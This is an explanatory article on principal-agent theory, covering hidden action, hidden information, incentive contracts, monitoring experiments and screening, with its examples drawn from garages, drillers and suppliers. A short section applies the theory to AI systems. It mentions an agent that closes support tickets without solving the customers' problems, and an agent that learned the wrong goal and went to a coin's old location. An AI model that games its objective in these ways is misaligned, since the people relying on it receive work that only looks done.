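# Information asymmetry between principals and agents as a source of misalignment

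## Principals, agents and what each of them knows

When one party has another carry out a task or make a decision on its behalf, economists call the first the principal and the second the agent. A car owner who leaves a faulty car at a garage is a principal, and the mechanic is the agent. The owner delegates both the repair and the decisions about what is wrong, which parts to replace and when the job is finished. Patients and doctors, shareholders and managers, and landlords and tenant farmers have the same relationship, and a growing literature describes people and AI systems in this way too.

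The owner wants a car that runs, at a low price, while the mechanic wants to earn well and go home on time. This is a conflict of interest, meaning a difference between the outcomes the agent is disposed to bring about and those the principal wants. The two also know different things, since the mechanic has had the engine open and the owner has not. An information asymmetry exists whenever one party knows something relevant to the task that the other does not.

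*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) uses car repair as an example of a market in which the seller is also the expert who decides what the buyer needs. A mechanic may replace more parts than the car requires (overtreatment), charge for a repair that leaves the car still not working properly (undertreatment), or make the right repair but bill for a filter he never changed (overcharging). The paper cites a US Department of Transportation survey, discussed by the economist Asher Wolinsky in the 1990s, that classed more than half of car repairs as unnecessary.

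*The Theory of Incentives I* (Laffont and Martimort, 2001) treats conflicting objectives and private information as the two basic ingredients of incentive theory. If the mechanic had no private information, the owner could write a contract that prescribed every step, and the mechanic's wish for an easy afternoon would not matter. If the two wanted the same thing, the mechanic would do what the owner would have asked for anyway. On the textbook account, a problem therefore requires both ingredients. The philosopher Travis LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, holds that unequal information can be enough by itself. One can also ask whether knowing more than someone is already a form of power over them.

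### Hidden action, hidden information and non-verifiability

In *The Economics of Agency*, Kenneth Arrow (1984) sorted principal-agent problems into hidden action and hidden information, according to what the principal cannot see. The older names for these, moral hazard and adverse selection, are still used, but Arrow thought they fitted only special cases because they came from insurance. A person with fire insurance has less reason to be careful (moral hazard), and people who expect to die young buy more life insurance than others at the same premium (adverse selection).

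Hidden action means that the principal cannot observe how the agent carries out the task. A car owner, for example, does not see whether the mechanic tightens the bolts. If the mechanic's work alone determined whether the car broke down, the owner could still judge the work by the result. Arrow therefore adds a second condition, that the agent's action affects the outcome without completely determining it. A car can break down after a good repair or run well after a bad one, so a mechanic who skimps can blame a breakdown on bad luck, and the owner cannot tell from a single repair whether that is true.

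Hidden information means that, before the parties set terms, the agent knows something about itself or the task that the principal does not. For example, a mechanic looks at a car, finds a loose cable and quotes for a new alternator. The owner could watch the whole job, and even take the old alternator home, without learning that the car never needed a new one. Arrow makes the general point that the principal may see the action and still not know whether it was the right one.

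The hidden fact may also concern the mechanic rather than the car. Economists call a private characteristic of the agent, such as its skill, costs or goals, the agent's type. A fast mechanic who could do a job for 60 may quote the 100 that a slower one would need and keep the extra 40. This gain is an information rent, which the agent gets only because the principal does not know what the agent knows.

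Non-verifiability is a different problem because the principal may know everything. Suppose the mechanic promised to fit a new alternator but fitted a reconditioned one. The owner notices and the mechanic admits it, but nobody wrote anything down. Laffont and Martimort treat separately the cases in which the principal and the agent end up with the same information but no third party, and in particular no court, can observe it. The promise is then hard to enforce because a court, which could order the mechanic to compensate the owner, cannot observe that he broke it.

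Dulleck and colleagues use "verifiability" differently, to mean the buyer's ability to check which service the seller provided. In a laboratory experiment with 936 participants, they compared markets with and without verifiability and liability, a rule that requires the seller to provide a service good enough to solve the buyer's problem. Verifiability rules out overcharging, and liability rules out undertreatment. Standard theory predicted that either one would make the market efficient. In the experiment, liability had a large effect, but verifiability had at best a minor one and did not by itself get buyers the service they needed.

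### What a contract has to achieve

Although the mechanic knows more, the owner can choose the terms of payment. Those terms have to meet two conditions. The participation condition is that the agent must do at least as well by accepting the job as by turning it down. The incentive condition is that, once the agent has accepted, doing what the principal asks must be the agent's own best choice, given what the agent alone knows or does.

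Here is an example of how the conditions work, using invented numbers. A car that still runs after a month is worth 1,000 to the owner, and one that has broken down again is worth nothing. Careful work takes time and effort that the mechanic values at 150, and it gives the repair a 90 per cent chance of lasting. Careless work takes time and effort valued at 50 and gives the repair a 50 per cent chance. Both parties care only about their average gain, and the mechanic would earn nothing elsewhere in the same hours.

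If the owner could watch the mechanic and make payment depend on careful work, the mechanic would accept a fee of 150, which covers his cost. The owner would gain 900 − 150 = 750 on average. This is the first best, the outcome the principal could obtain if it knew everything the agent knows and could contract on it. Laffont and Martimort point out that delegation then costs the principal nothing, because the owner does as well as if he had the mechanic's skill and made the repair himself.

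If the owner goes home and can no longer watch the mechanic, a flat fee of 150 still meets the participation condition but fails the incentive condition, because the mechanic can take the money, work carelessly and save 100. The owner's average gain then drops to 500 − 150 = 350.

An owner who pays only when the car still runs after a month does better. If the fee for success is *t* and a failed repair earns nothing, careful work is the mechanic's best choice when

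0.9*t* − 150 ≥ 0.5*t* − 50,

which means that *t* must be at least 250. At that fee the mechanic receives 225 on average, which more than covers his cost, so he accepts as well. The owner gains 900 − 225 = 675.

Agency loss is what the principal loses, compared with the first best, because it relies on the agent. Here it is 400 under the flat fee and 75 under the payment for success. Of the 400, the mechanic gains 100, and nobody gets the other 300, which is the value of repairs that would have lasted. The 75 all goes to the mechanic, who does the work properly but must be paid extra to do so unobserved.

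When the agent hides a fact rather than an action, the incentive condition applies to what the agent reports. Suppose the owner agrees in advance to pay one price for a small fault and a higher one for a big fault. The condition is that a mechanic who finds a small fault does at least as well by reporting it as by claiming a big one. Laffont and Martimort show that the offers that would be best under full information fail this test. Those offers just cover each type of agent's costs, so a low-cost agent gains by taking the terms meant for a high-cost agent.

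Much of this framework goes back to *The Economic Theory of Agency* (Ross, 1973), which set it out as "the principal's problem". The agent chooses an act *a*. Chance then determines the state of the world θ, and the two together produce a payoff *w*(*a*, θ). The principal has promised the agent a fee *f*(*w*) that depends only on the payoff. The agent picks the act that maximises its expected utility from the fee, E[*G*(*f*(*w*))]. The principal picks the fee schedule that maximises its own expected utility from what remains, E[*U*(*w* − *f*)]. In doing so, it must account for the agent's choice of act (the incentive condition) and leave the agent some minimum of expected utility (the participation condition). Ross assumed that the fee could not depend on the act itself, because otherwise the principal could write a schedule that forced the act it wanted.

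In Ross's model, the agent's choice of act requires no effort, so its interests can differ from the principal's only because the two have different attitudes to risk. When their attitudes to the risky payoff coincide under the fee schedule, the agent chooses what the principal would have chosen. Arrow's version adds effort, so the agent weighs the expected utility of the fee against the burden of the action, as the mechanic does with his 150 and his 50.

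Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, focused more on who bears the cost when no fee is perfect than on designing the best fee. They studied companies whose managers run them with other people's money, a worry they trace back to Adam Smith. They divided agency costs into three parts. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends to check and control the agent's work, as when the car owner pays a second garage to inspect it. Bonding costs are what the agent spends to reassure the principal, for example on a written guarantee. The residual loss is the harm to the principal from decisions that still go against its interests despite this spending.

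The sum differs slightly from agency loss because it includes money that the agent spends. Jensen and Meckling also counted budget limits, operating rules and pay schemes as "monitoring", so the extra 75 in the example probably belongs in that category. They doubted that anyone could reduce the sum to zero.

### Diverging goals and diverging results

In writing on AI, misalignment means that an agent's conduct serves ends the principal did not intend. The term covers two situations that are easily confused. In the first, the agent's goals diverge from the principal's, as when a mechanic who wants to sell parts talks a car's owner into a gearbox. In the second, the agent is trying to help, but the result is not what the principal wanted. For example, a mechanic told to "make it quiet" packs the engine bay with padding, although the owner wanted him to fix whatever was making the noise.

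Researchers currently use "misaligned" in two ways. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) contrasts Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, who call goals misaligned when they are undesirable from a human perspective, with Joe Carlsmith, who applies the word to unintended behaviour that stems from a fault in the system's objectives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* follows the first usage and calls a model misaligned when it acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions.

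*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions in which software developers worked with AI programming agents, defines misalignment as a visible breakdown that the developer had to correct, whatever the system was pursuing. Misalignment defined this way can be counted, but the count excludes any mistake that the developer does not notice, or corrects without comment. Unequal information makes unnoticed mistakes more likely.

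Bad results can also suggest misalignment where there is none. The mechanic may carefully fit a part that turns out to be defective. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) objects to outcome-based definitions because an aligned system can do harm by accident, a misaligned one may happen to do none, and almost any harm looks "unintended" if nobody specified the intention beforehand. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) instead defines misalignment by its cause, which rules out cases like the defective part. It calls behaviour misaligned if the system produces harmful outputs for reasons that its designers would not endorse and that the system could in principle predict, whether those reasons lie in its internal goals or in its training.

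### An AI system in the agent's role

An AI system has no wages or free time to gain, so its conflict of interest with a principal must have another source. One source is the reward function, the numerical score that developers train or design the system to maximise. A chess program might score 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, which captures what its developers want quite well, but few tasks are so easy to score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent told to "resolve tickets quickly", which closes customers' tickets without solving their problems. LaCroix argues that artificial agents differ from human ones here because they have no values of their own to begin with, and the conflict arises because people cannot specify an objective completely and correctly. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a sensible score. The *International AI Safety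 Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

The other features of the garage apply more directly to AI systems. People give these systems real decisions and access to data and tools, and the systems work with information their principals lack. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) lists three sources of this asymmetry: the contents of the agent's context window (the limited stretch of text it can work from at once), the computation inside the model, and reasoning steps that the principal sees only in part or not at all. The principal in this account may be a person or another AI system that assigns subtasks. Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude uses the word "principals"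 for three parties: the company itself, the operators who build products on Claude, and the people who use those products.

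## Hidden action: when the principal cannot see what the agent does

The car owner could not watch the mechanic, but he got careful work by paying only if the repair lasted. This meant paying 75 more than the work cost the mechanic. A second example with simpler numbers shows where this extra cost comes from and when a principal would rather go without the effort than pay it.

### Paying for effort that nobody sees

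A landowner hires a driller to find water. Water is worth 100 to her, and a dry hole is worth nothing. The driller has an 80 per cent chance of finding water if he studies the ground first, and a 40 per cent chance if he just picks a spot. Studying the ground takes time and effort that he values at 10. His other costs are the same either way, so we can ignore them. He has no better job to go to, and both care only about their average gain.

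The landowner can pay the agent nothing, but she cannot fine him, however badly the job goes. Economists call this rule limited liability. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (2020) traces this version of the hidden-action model to the economist David Sappington, who published it in 1983.

If the landowner can see whether the driller studies the ground, she offers him 10 for doing it and gains 80 − 10 = 70 on average. Without the effort she would gain only 40, so 70 is the first best.

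If she cannot see it, a flat fee fails for the same reason as it did with the mechanic, so she has to pay for water instead. With a bonus *b* for finding it and nothing for a dry hole, the driller studies the ground only if

0.8*b* − 10 ≥ 0.4*b*,

which means that *b* must be at least 25. She then pays him 20 on average. Half of that covers his effort and the other half is an information rent, so her own gain falls to 60. As with the mechanic, the work gets done and the agent receives everything the principal loses.

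Now suppose water is worth only 45. The effort is still worth making, because it costs 10 and raises the average value of the hole from 18 to 36. A landowner who could see the effort would pay for it and gain 26. One who cannot see it would still have to pay 20 on average to get it, leaving her with 16, so she does better to pay nothing and accept 18. This time nobody gets the missing 8. The landowner chose these terms knowing the driller would skip the study, so his skipping it does not show that he is lazy. With these probabilities, the effort is worth its cost whenever water is worth more than 25, but she pays for it only when water is worth more than 50.

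*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) applies the same model to AI. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually charge by subscription or per token (a small piece of text), so a customer pays the same whether the work is good or bad. For an AI agent that writes a marketing campaign, the paper suggests tying payment to profit or audience engagement.

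### Selling the project to the agent

If the driller has savings and does not mind risk, the landowner can avoid the loss altogether by selling him the right to the water for 70 before he drills. He keeps the full 100 if he finds water. On average, he breaks even with effort (80 − 10 − 70 = 0) and loses 30 without it, so he studies the ground. The landowner receives 70 whatever he does, so she does not need to observe his effort.

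Harris and Raviv (1979) proved a general version of this in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information*. When the agent is risk neutral (it cares only about its average gain), no contract does better than one in which the agent pays the principal a fixed sum and keeps whatever the project yields, even if the alternative contract can depend on the agent's action and on luck as well as the result. Monitoring such an agent is therefore worth nothing to the principal.

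An outright sale exposes the driller to a larger loss than necessary. A gap of 25 between what he gets for water and what he gets for a dry hole is enough to make him study the ground. A fee of 15 for water and a penalty of 10 for a dry hole create that gap, and they cost the landowner only 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 10 = 10 on average. The driller then needs to be able to lose only 10, instead of the 70 he could lose under the sale. If he can afford to lose only 4, she can charge him 4 for a dry hole and pay him 21 for water, which gives her 64 on average and leaves him a rent of 6.

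The landowner knows equally little about the driller's work in all these cases, but her loss ranges from 10 to nothing depending on how much he can afford to lose. In this model, then, hidden action and a conflict of interest produce an agency loss only if something also stops the agent from bearing the consequences of its actions.

Limited wealth is one such obstacle and dislike of risk is another. Suppose the driller has plenty of savings but prefers a certain 10 to a gamble that pays 10 on average. He might want an extra 4 to accept a gap of 25 between his pay after good luck and after bad luck. The landowner would then gain 66. Unlike the rent, this 4 only compensates the driller for the risk and leaves him no better off. A landowner who is indifferent to risk could have borne that risk without extra pay.

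### What pay should depend on

In *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), Bengt Holmström studied agents who dislike both effort and risk. A flat fee protects such an agent from bad luck but gives it no reason to work when unobserved, so the principal may offer a bonus for good results, which makes the agent's pay depend partly on chance. The best contract balances insurance against incentives. Holmström showed that, under his assumptions, this contract always leaves the two parties worse off than the first best, the contract they could agree on if the principal could observe the agent's effort.

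In one of his examples, which is similar to the garage, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks down. If the owner could see the effort, the best terms would be an effort of 1 and a flat fee of 1/4. If she sees only the time *x* that the machine ran, the best fee is (1/4 + *x*/2)², which is 1/16 if the machine fails at once and rises the longer it runs. The repairman's effort then falls to 1/2, so the machine runs half as long on average.

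How strong the incentive should be depends on how much risk comes with it. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström gives a formula for an agent who receives a fixed wage plus a share α of what it produces:

α = 1 / (1 + *r*σ²*c*″).

Here *r* measures how much the agent dislikes risk, σ² is the variance of the luck in the result, and *c*″ measures how steeply the cost of further effort rises. An agent who doesn't mind risk (*r* = 0) should get the whole output, which amounts to buying the project. If *r*σ²*c*″ equals 1, the best share is a half, and if the variance then triples, it drops to a quarter.

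The principal can also look for better evidence than the result alone. With two levels of effort, high and low, Holmström's optimal pay depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result under high effort divided by its probability under low effort. For the driller this ratio is 0.8/0.4 = 2 for water and 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 for a dry hole. The agent gets a bonus when the ratio is above 1 and a penalty when it is below 1, and both grow with the strength of the evidence. Holmström points out that this is odd, because the principal designed the contract so that the agent would work and already knows that it did. The penalty is still necessary, because without it the agent would not have worked.

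Holmström's main result, the informativeness principle, follows from this. An additional signal *y* is worth using in the contract if and only if it carries information about the agent's action that the result *x* does not already carry. Formally, *y* is useless when the joint probability of *x* and *y*, given the action *a*, splits into two factors,

*f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) · *h*(*x*; *a*),

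because the action then affects only the second factor, which does not contain *y*.

Even an unreliable witness can pass this test. Suppose a neighbour sometimes looks over the landowner's fence. He reports that the driller studied the ground nine times in ten when the driller did, and mistakenly reports it half the time when the driller did not. The neighbour's errors do not depend on whether there is water. The landowner pays only if the driller finds water and the neighbour says he studied the ground. The driller collects with probability 0.72 if he makes the effort and 0.2 if he does not, so a fee of about 19.2 is enough to make him do it. The landowner's average payment falls from 20 to about 13.8, and her gain rises from 60 to about 66.2.

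The amount of water, however, should not affect his pay if studying the ground changes only the chance of finding any. Holmström used the same reasoning to explain why insurance policies have deductibles, the fixed part of a loss that the customer pays. If taking care makes a burglary less likely but does not change how much is lost when one happens, the customer should pay a fixed sum for any burglary, and an insurer that is indifferent to risk should cover the rest.

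A signal about luck can be as useful as one about effort. The repairman should earn more when the machine fails because of a part he does not control than when it fails after the same time because of a part he does control. For the same reason, the results of other agents in similar conditions can help the principal judge a bad result. Holmström warns in the lecture that such comparisons can have side effects. Colleagues may stop cooperating if their employer compares them with each other, and an oil executive may invest badly if their pay does not depend on the oil price.

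*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* describes the principle as widely believed to be the most robust result in the field, and notes that researchers have tested whether chief executives' pay is efficient by looking for informative signals that their contracts leave out. However, the principle does not determine how much a signal is worth, and a useful signal may cost more than it saves. Holmström suggested saving money by investigating only when the result is bad, or by checking at random. Limited liability also restricts the principle. A dry hole already earns the driller nothing, so a report that only helps distinguish between dry holes will usually save the landowner nothing.

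In theory, a contract that uses every informative signal can become very complicated, and it may pay less for a better result. It also depends on the principal knowing how likely each result is under each action. Many real contracts give the agent a fixed share instead. In a small example by Dütting and colleagues, with three possible actions and three possible results, the best fixed share gives the principal 3, compared with 3.5 from the best contract of any kind. Holmström argues that the simple contract is harder to game, an advantage that such calculations miss. A salesperson who has already met a monthly target, or has no hope of meeting it, will push the next sale into the following month, while one who earns the same on every sale has no reason to delay.

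### Cameras in classrooms and auditors in factories

Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012), in *Incentives Work*, tested monitoring in village schools in Rajasthan, India. Seva Mandir, a non-governmental organisation, ran the schools with one teacher each, so a school closed whenever its teacher stayed away. Before the experiment, teachers were absent 44 per cent of the time. Seva Mandir then gave cameras to the teachers of 57 randomly selected schools and told them to have a pupil photograph the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. The cameras stamped each picture with a time that teachers could not alter. A day counted as worked if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children.

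The teachers with cameras received 500 rupees a month for up to ten days of attendance and 50 rupees for each further day. Teachers in 56 comparison schools received a flat 1,000 rupees a month and were reminded that Seva Mandir could dismiss them for repeated absence, though it dismissed nobody during the study.

Researchers made unannounced visits to both groups every month for 30 months and found 21 per cent of teachers absent in the camera schools and 42 per cent in the comparison schools. After a year, pupils in the camera schools scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests. When the schools were open, teachers in the two groups were equally likely to be teaching, even though an agent whose pay depends on one part of the job may neglect the rest. Cheating was rare. Teachers appeared in valid photographs at both ends of a day but missed the middle of it in only 4 per cent of the cases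 that the researchers could check.

The experiment changed monitoring and pay together, and no group had cameras with flat pay. To separate the two, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan used the ten-day threshold. A teacher who has been ill too long to get past ten days that month earns nothing extra by coming in, though the camera still records every absence. Teachers in this position became more likely to attend as soon as a new month began, while those who had already passed ten days showed no such jump. The researchers also used data from the camera schools to build a statistical model of teachers' choices. With the bonus set to zero, the model predicted attendance close to that in the comparison schools, so the money alone could explain the difference. This evidence is indirect, but it fits the theory well, since better information helped by giving the employer something to base pay on.

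Most monitoring relies on people, who may take bribes or have other reasons to ignore what they see, which makes the monitor an agent too. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state regulator, covering 473 plants (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

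Researchers found that the existing audit system hid most violations. Auditors in the comparison group reported only 7 per cent of readings for particulates, a type of air pollution, as above the legal limit. When staff from independent engineering colleges measured the same plants again, 59 per cent of readings were above it. The auditors reported 73 per cent of their readings as just under the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the repeat measurements. Many auditors had probably skipped some required measurements. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, would have cost around 40,000.

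For about half the plants, the researchers changed the auditors' terms in four ways. They assigned auditors at random, so that a plant could not choose a lenient one. They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. They had the colleges repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings. In the second year, they also made the fee depend on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

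Auditors in the comparison group falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limits. The new terms cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution in the plants on the new terms, so the improvement did not simply come from more honest firms joining the scheme.

The plants also responded, cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Part of this estimate comes from a few extremely high readings in the comparison group, and capping them reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limits did not rise significantly.

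The researchers could not say how much each of the four changes contributed. Auditors reported sharply higher pollution when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay itself mattered, but that comparison was not randomised. Any one change probably would not have worked alone. Repeat measurements would do little good if plants could still pick lenient auditors, and random assignment would not help if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring.

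### When it is better not to look

In Holmström's model, extra information about the agent never hurts the principal, because she can commit to a contract based on it and ignore anything useless. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) studied experts whose pay does not depend on results and who care mainly about their reputation. He found that the principal can benefit from seeing the consequences of a decision, but that seeing the decision itself can lead the expert to make worse decisions.

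Prat's example is abstract, but it could describe an investment manager deciding whether to buy shares in a company that may soon receive a takeover bid. Buying is right only if a bid is coming, and the chance of that is one half. The manager is equally likely to be good or bad, and does not know which. A good manager always spots a coming bid, but when there is none, his hunch is right only half the time. A bad manager's hunch is right half the time in either case.

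Suppose first that the investor sees only whether the decision was right. A right decision raises her estimate of the probability that the manager is good from 1/2 to 3/5, and a wrong one lowers it. The manager wants to be right as often as possible, so he follows his hunch and is right with probability 5/8.

Now suppose the investor also sees whether the manager bought, and expects him to follow his hunch. If he did not buy and a bid came, she knows he is bad, because a good manager would have spotted it. If he bought and a bid came, her estimate that he is good rises to 2/3. If no bid came, her estimate stays at 1/2 whatever he did. Buying therefore never looks worse than not buying and may look better, so he will buy even when his hunch is against it, and she can no longer expect him to follow his hunch. The best she can then get is a manager who makes the same choice every time, which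 is right only half the time and tells her nothing about his ability.

The manager in this example is trying to look able rather than avoiding work. Once the investor can see his choices, that goal no longer leads him to use what he knows. According to Prat, observing an expert's choices does harm only when one of the expert's possible hunches is a strong enough sign of ability. His argument also assumes that the principal and the expert cannot sign a long-term contract that ties pay to results.

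Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that seeing the consequences of an agent's action can also hurt the principal when one kind of mistake does much more harm than another. For example, a doctor who wants to be proved right will choose the most likely diagnosis. The patient may be better off with a doctor who tests for a less likely disease that would be far more dangerous to miss.

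Crémer (1995), in *Arm's Length Relationships*, identified a different danger: easy access to information can make a principal's threats less believable. Suppose the landowner warns her driller that she will never hire him again if he drills a dry well. If she knows only the result, she has little reason to change her mind afterwards. But if she can easily find out that he is a skilled driller who had bad luck, she will want to keep him. He can foresee this, so the warning gives him less reason to study the ground before drilling. Crémer's argument does not contradict Holmström's, because Holmström assumed that the principal would stick to the terms she had set. A principal who cannot trust herself to do that may get more effort from the agent by limiting what she can learn about him.

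## Hidden information: when the principal cannot tell what kind of agent it has

The landowner could not see whether her driller studied the ground, but she knew how skilled he was and what the work cost him, so she could calculate the bonus that would make him do it. Many principals lack such knowledge of the agent's type, so they have to set terms without knowing what kind of agent will accept.

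### How bad cars drive out good ones

Suppose half the used cars for sale are good and half are bad. A good car is worth 800 to its owner and 1,000 to a buyer, and a bad one is worth 200 to its owner and 400 to a buyer. Every car is worth more to a buyer, so ideally all would be sold. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so they will pay at most 700, the average value to them. Owners of good cars refuse that price, which leaves only bad cars on sale, and buyers who realise this will pay at most 400. If at least two-thirds of the cars were good, the average would reach 800 and both kinds could sell.

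Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) showed that with many grades of quality the whole market can disappear. In round numbers, his model has cars worth between 0 and 2,000 to their owners, with every value equally likely, and each car is worth 50% more to buyers. At a price of 1,000, owners offer only the cars worth less than 1,000 to them. Those cars are worth an average of 500 to their owners and 750 to buyers, so nobody will pay 1,000. If the price drops to 750, owners withdraw the best of the remaining cars, and the rest are worth an average of about 560 to buyers. At any price, the cars on offer are worth on average only three-quarters of that price to buyers. No car sells, although each sale would have created an average gain of 500.

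The market fails because owners know more about their cars than buyers do. If owners knew as little as buyers, they would value any car at 1,000 and buyers would value it at 1,500, so the cars would sell. The market can fail even if nobody lies. The owner of a good car would willingly tell the truth about it, but buyers could not rely on that claim because the owner of a bad car could say the same thing.

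Akerlof used this reasoning to explain why people over 65 had trouble buying health insurance. Each premium increase drives away the healthier customers, which raises the average cost of insuring the rest. He cited a 1956 American survey in which 63 per cent of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31 per cent of those over 65. The figures fit his explanation but do not prove it, because many Americans got insurance through their jobs and lost it when they retired.

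Sellers and governments have found ways to limit the problem. A guarantee moves the risk of a bad product to the seller, a brand name lets disappointed customers avoid the brand next time, and a licence shows that a doctor or lawyer has reached a certain standard.

### A menu for two kinds of supplier

Buyers in Akerlof's model pay one price for every car, but a principal who can offer several sets of terms may get different types of agent to choose different ones. Economists call this screening.

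Suppose a buyer wants a supplier to make *q* units of something. Together they are worth 10*q* − *q*²/2 to her, so each further unit is worth less than the one before. The supplier's cost per unit is either 2 or 4, with equal probability. Only he knows which, and he can turn down any offer.

If she knew his cost, she would buy units until their marginal value, 10 − *q*, equalled the marginal cost of making them. She would buy 8 units from a low-cost supplier for 16, or 6 units from a high-cost supplier for 24, just covering the supplier's costs in each case. She would gain 32 in the first case and 18 in the second, so the first best is 25 on average.

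If she does not know his cost and offers both deals, a low-cost supplier will take the deal meant for a high-cost one. He makes 6 units at a cost of 12, receives 24 and keeps 12. To get him to make 8 units instead, she would have to pay him 28, which leaves him the same gain of 12. Her average gain would then be 19.

She can do better by making the high-cost deal less tempting to a low-cost supplier. That deal pays 4 per unit, and a low-cost supplier who takes it spends 2, so every unit she removes from it reduces his rent by 2. The sixth unit is worth 4.5 to her and costs a high-cost supplier 4 to make, so she loses 0.5 by giving it up. She would lose 1.5 on the fifth and 2.5 on the fourth. Since the two types are equally likely, she can compare these losses directly with the saving of 2, so she gives up the sixth and fifth units and keeps the fourth.

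| | Units | Payment | Supplier's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cost of 2 | 8 | 16 | 0 | 32 |
| Known cost of 4 | 6 | 24 | 0 | 18 |
| Hidden cost of 2 | 8 | 24 | 8 | 24 |
| Hidden cost of 4 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The low-cost supplier now keeps a rent of 8 whichever deal he takes, so he is willing to take the one meant for him. The buyer's average gain falls from 25 to 20. On average, 4 of the 5 she loses goes to the supplier, and the other 1 is the value of the missing units, which nobody gets.

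She cuts the high-cost supplier's order only to make it less profitable for a low-cost supplier to imitate him. She has no reason to change the low-cost supplier's order for 8 units, because a high-cost supplier who took that deal would lose 8.

If the chance of a low cost is ν, the best order from a high-cost supplier satisfies

10 − *q* = 4 + 2ν/(1 − ν).

The last term is the cost of the extra rent that a larger order would create. It grows as low-cost suppliers become more common, and at ν = 3/4 the buyer orders nothing from high-cost suppliers. The buyer then offers only the deal of 8 units for 16, which leaves no rent. A low-cost supplier therefore earns a rent only if the buyer also wants to buy from high-cost ones.

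The rent also depends on the supplier knowing his cost when he signs. If they sign before he learns it, the buyer can promise to pay the full value of whatever he delivers, minus 25. He will then make 8 units and gain 7 if his cost is low, or make 6 units and lose 7 if it is high. On average he breaks even and she gets her first best of 25. This is the same solution as selling the water to the driller, and it has the same limits. It also fails if the supplier can walk away from a loss.

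### Why it is enough to study honest reports

The buyer cannot get more than 20 by a cleverer method, such as a longer menu or several rounds of haggling. This follows from a result called the revelation principle, which Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, explains with an imaginary mediator whom everyone trusts. An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. For any equilibrium under any set of rules, the mediator can produce the same outcome with a scheme that asks people for their private information and makes honesty their best choice.

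To see why, suppose the mediator knows how each person would have behaved under the original rules. People tell him the truth, he works out what lie each would have told, and he applies the original rules to those lies. Anyone who could gain by lying to the mediator could also have gained by behaving differently under the original rules, but in an equilibrium nobody can gain that way.

In one of Myerson's examples, a seller owns an object worth either 0 or 80 to him, and a buyer values it at either 20 or 100. Each value is equally likely, and each person knows only their own. Both report a value to a mediator, and if the buyer's is higher, the mediator proposes the price halfway between them. When the buyer is honest, a seller with a value of 0 expects a profit of 30 from telling the truth and 45 from claiming 80, so he lies. In one equilibrium, the buyer is honest and the seller always claims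 80, so they trade at 90 whenever the buyer's value is 100. The mediator could get the same result without lying by either person if he ignored the seller's report and proposed 90 whenever the buyer reported 100.

The principle is useful because it reduces an endless search through possible schemes to a short one. Myerson had to compare only honest schemes to show that these two traders will miss a worthwhile trade at least one time in twelve, whatever rules they use. Similarly, the supplier can be only one of two types, so the buyer needs only a menu of two deals, and the most she can get is 20. She still has to pay the rent of 8 to make honesty worthwhile for the supplier.

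The argument assumes that the principal will keep to the terms after learning the agent's type. When a supplier chooses the 4-unit deal, the buyer learns that his cost is 4, and both could then gain by adding two more units. But a low-cost supplier who expects this will also choose the 4-unit deal and wait for the better offer. He will also be unwilling to reveal his low cost if he thinks the buyer will then cut his payment to 16.

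The agent must know its own type and understand the rules well enough to find its best response. Whether an AI system has a settled type to report is disputed. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) adds that the principle does not deal with multiple equilibria. A scheme that makes honesty an equilibrium may also have dishonest equilibria, and the principle does not predict which one people will end up in.

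Hidden information does no damage if the agent has nothing to gain from lying. Myerson gives the example of a project that costs 100 and pays 240 if it succeeds. It succeeds half the time under a competent manager and a quarter of the time under an incompetent one, so it is worth funding only if the manager is competent. The manager knows whether he is, but the investors don't. If the job pays no more than his time is worth elsewhere, they can ask him. A generous bonus for success would give an incompetent manager a reason to lie. Such bonuses are the usual remedy for hidden action, so reducing that problem can make hidden information more damaging.

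### Regulating a firm with unknown costs

Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, applied this method to a monopoly, such as a water company, that knows its costs better than its regulator does. The regulator asks the firm to report its cost and sets the price and a subsidy according to the answer. The regulator designs these rules to maximise a weighted sum of consumers' gains and the firm's profit, while ensuring that the firm does not make a loss and has no reason to misreport.

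The supplier example illustrates this if 10*q* − *q*²/2 is now the value of the product to consumers. Suppose first that the regulator gives the firm's profit no weight. A firm that reports a cost of 2 must charge 2. It sells 8 units and receives a subsidy of 8. A firm that reports a cost of 4 may charge 6, but it sells only 4 units and has to pay the regulator 8. A low-cost firm makes a profit of 8 with either report, so it has no reason to lie.

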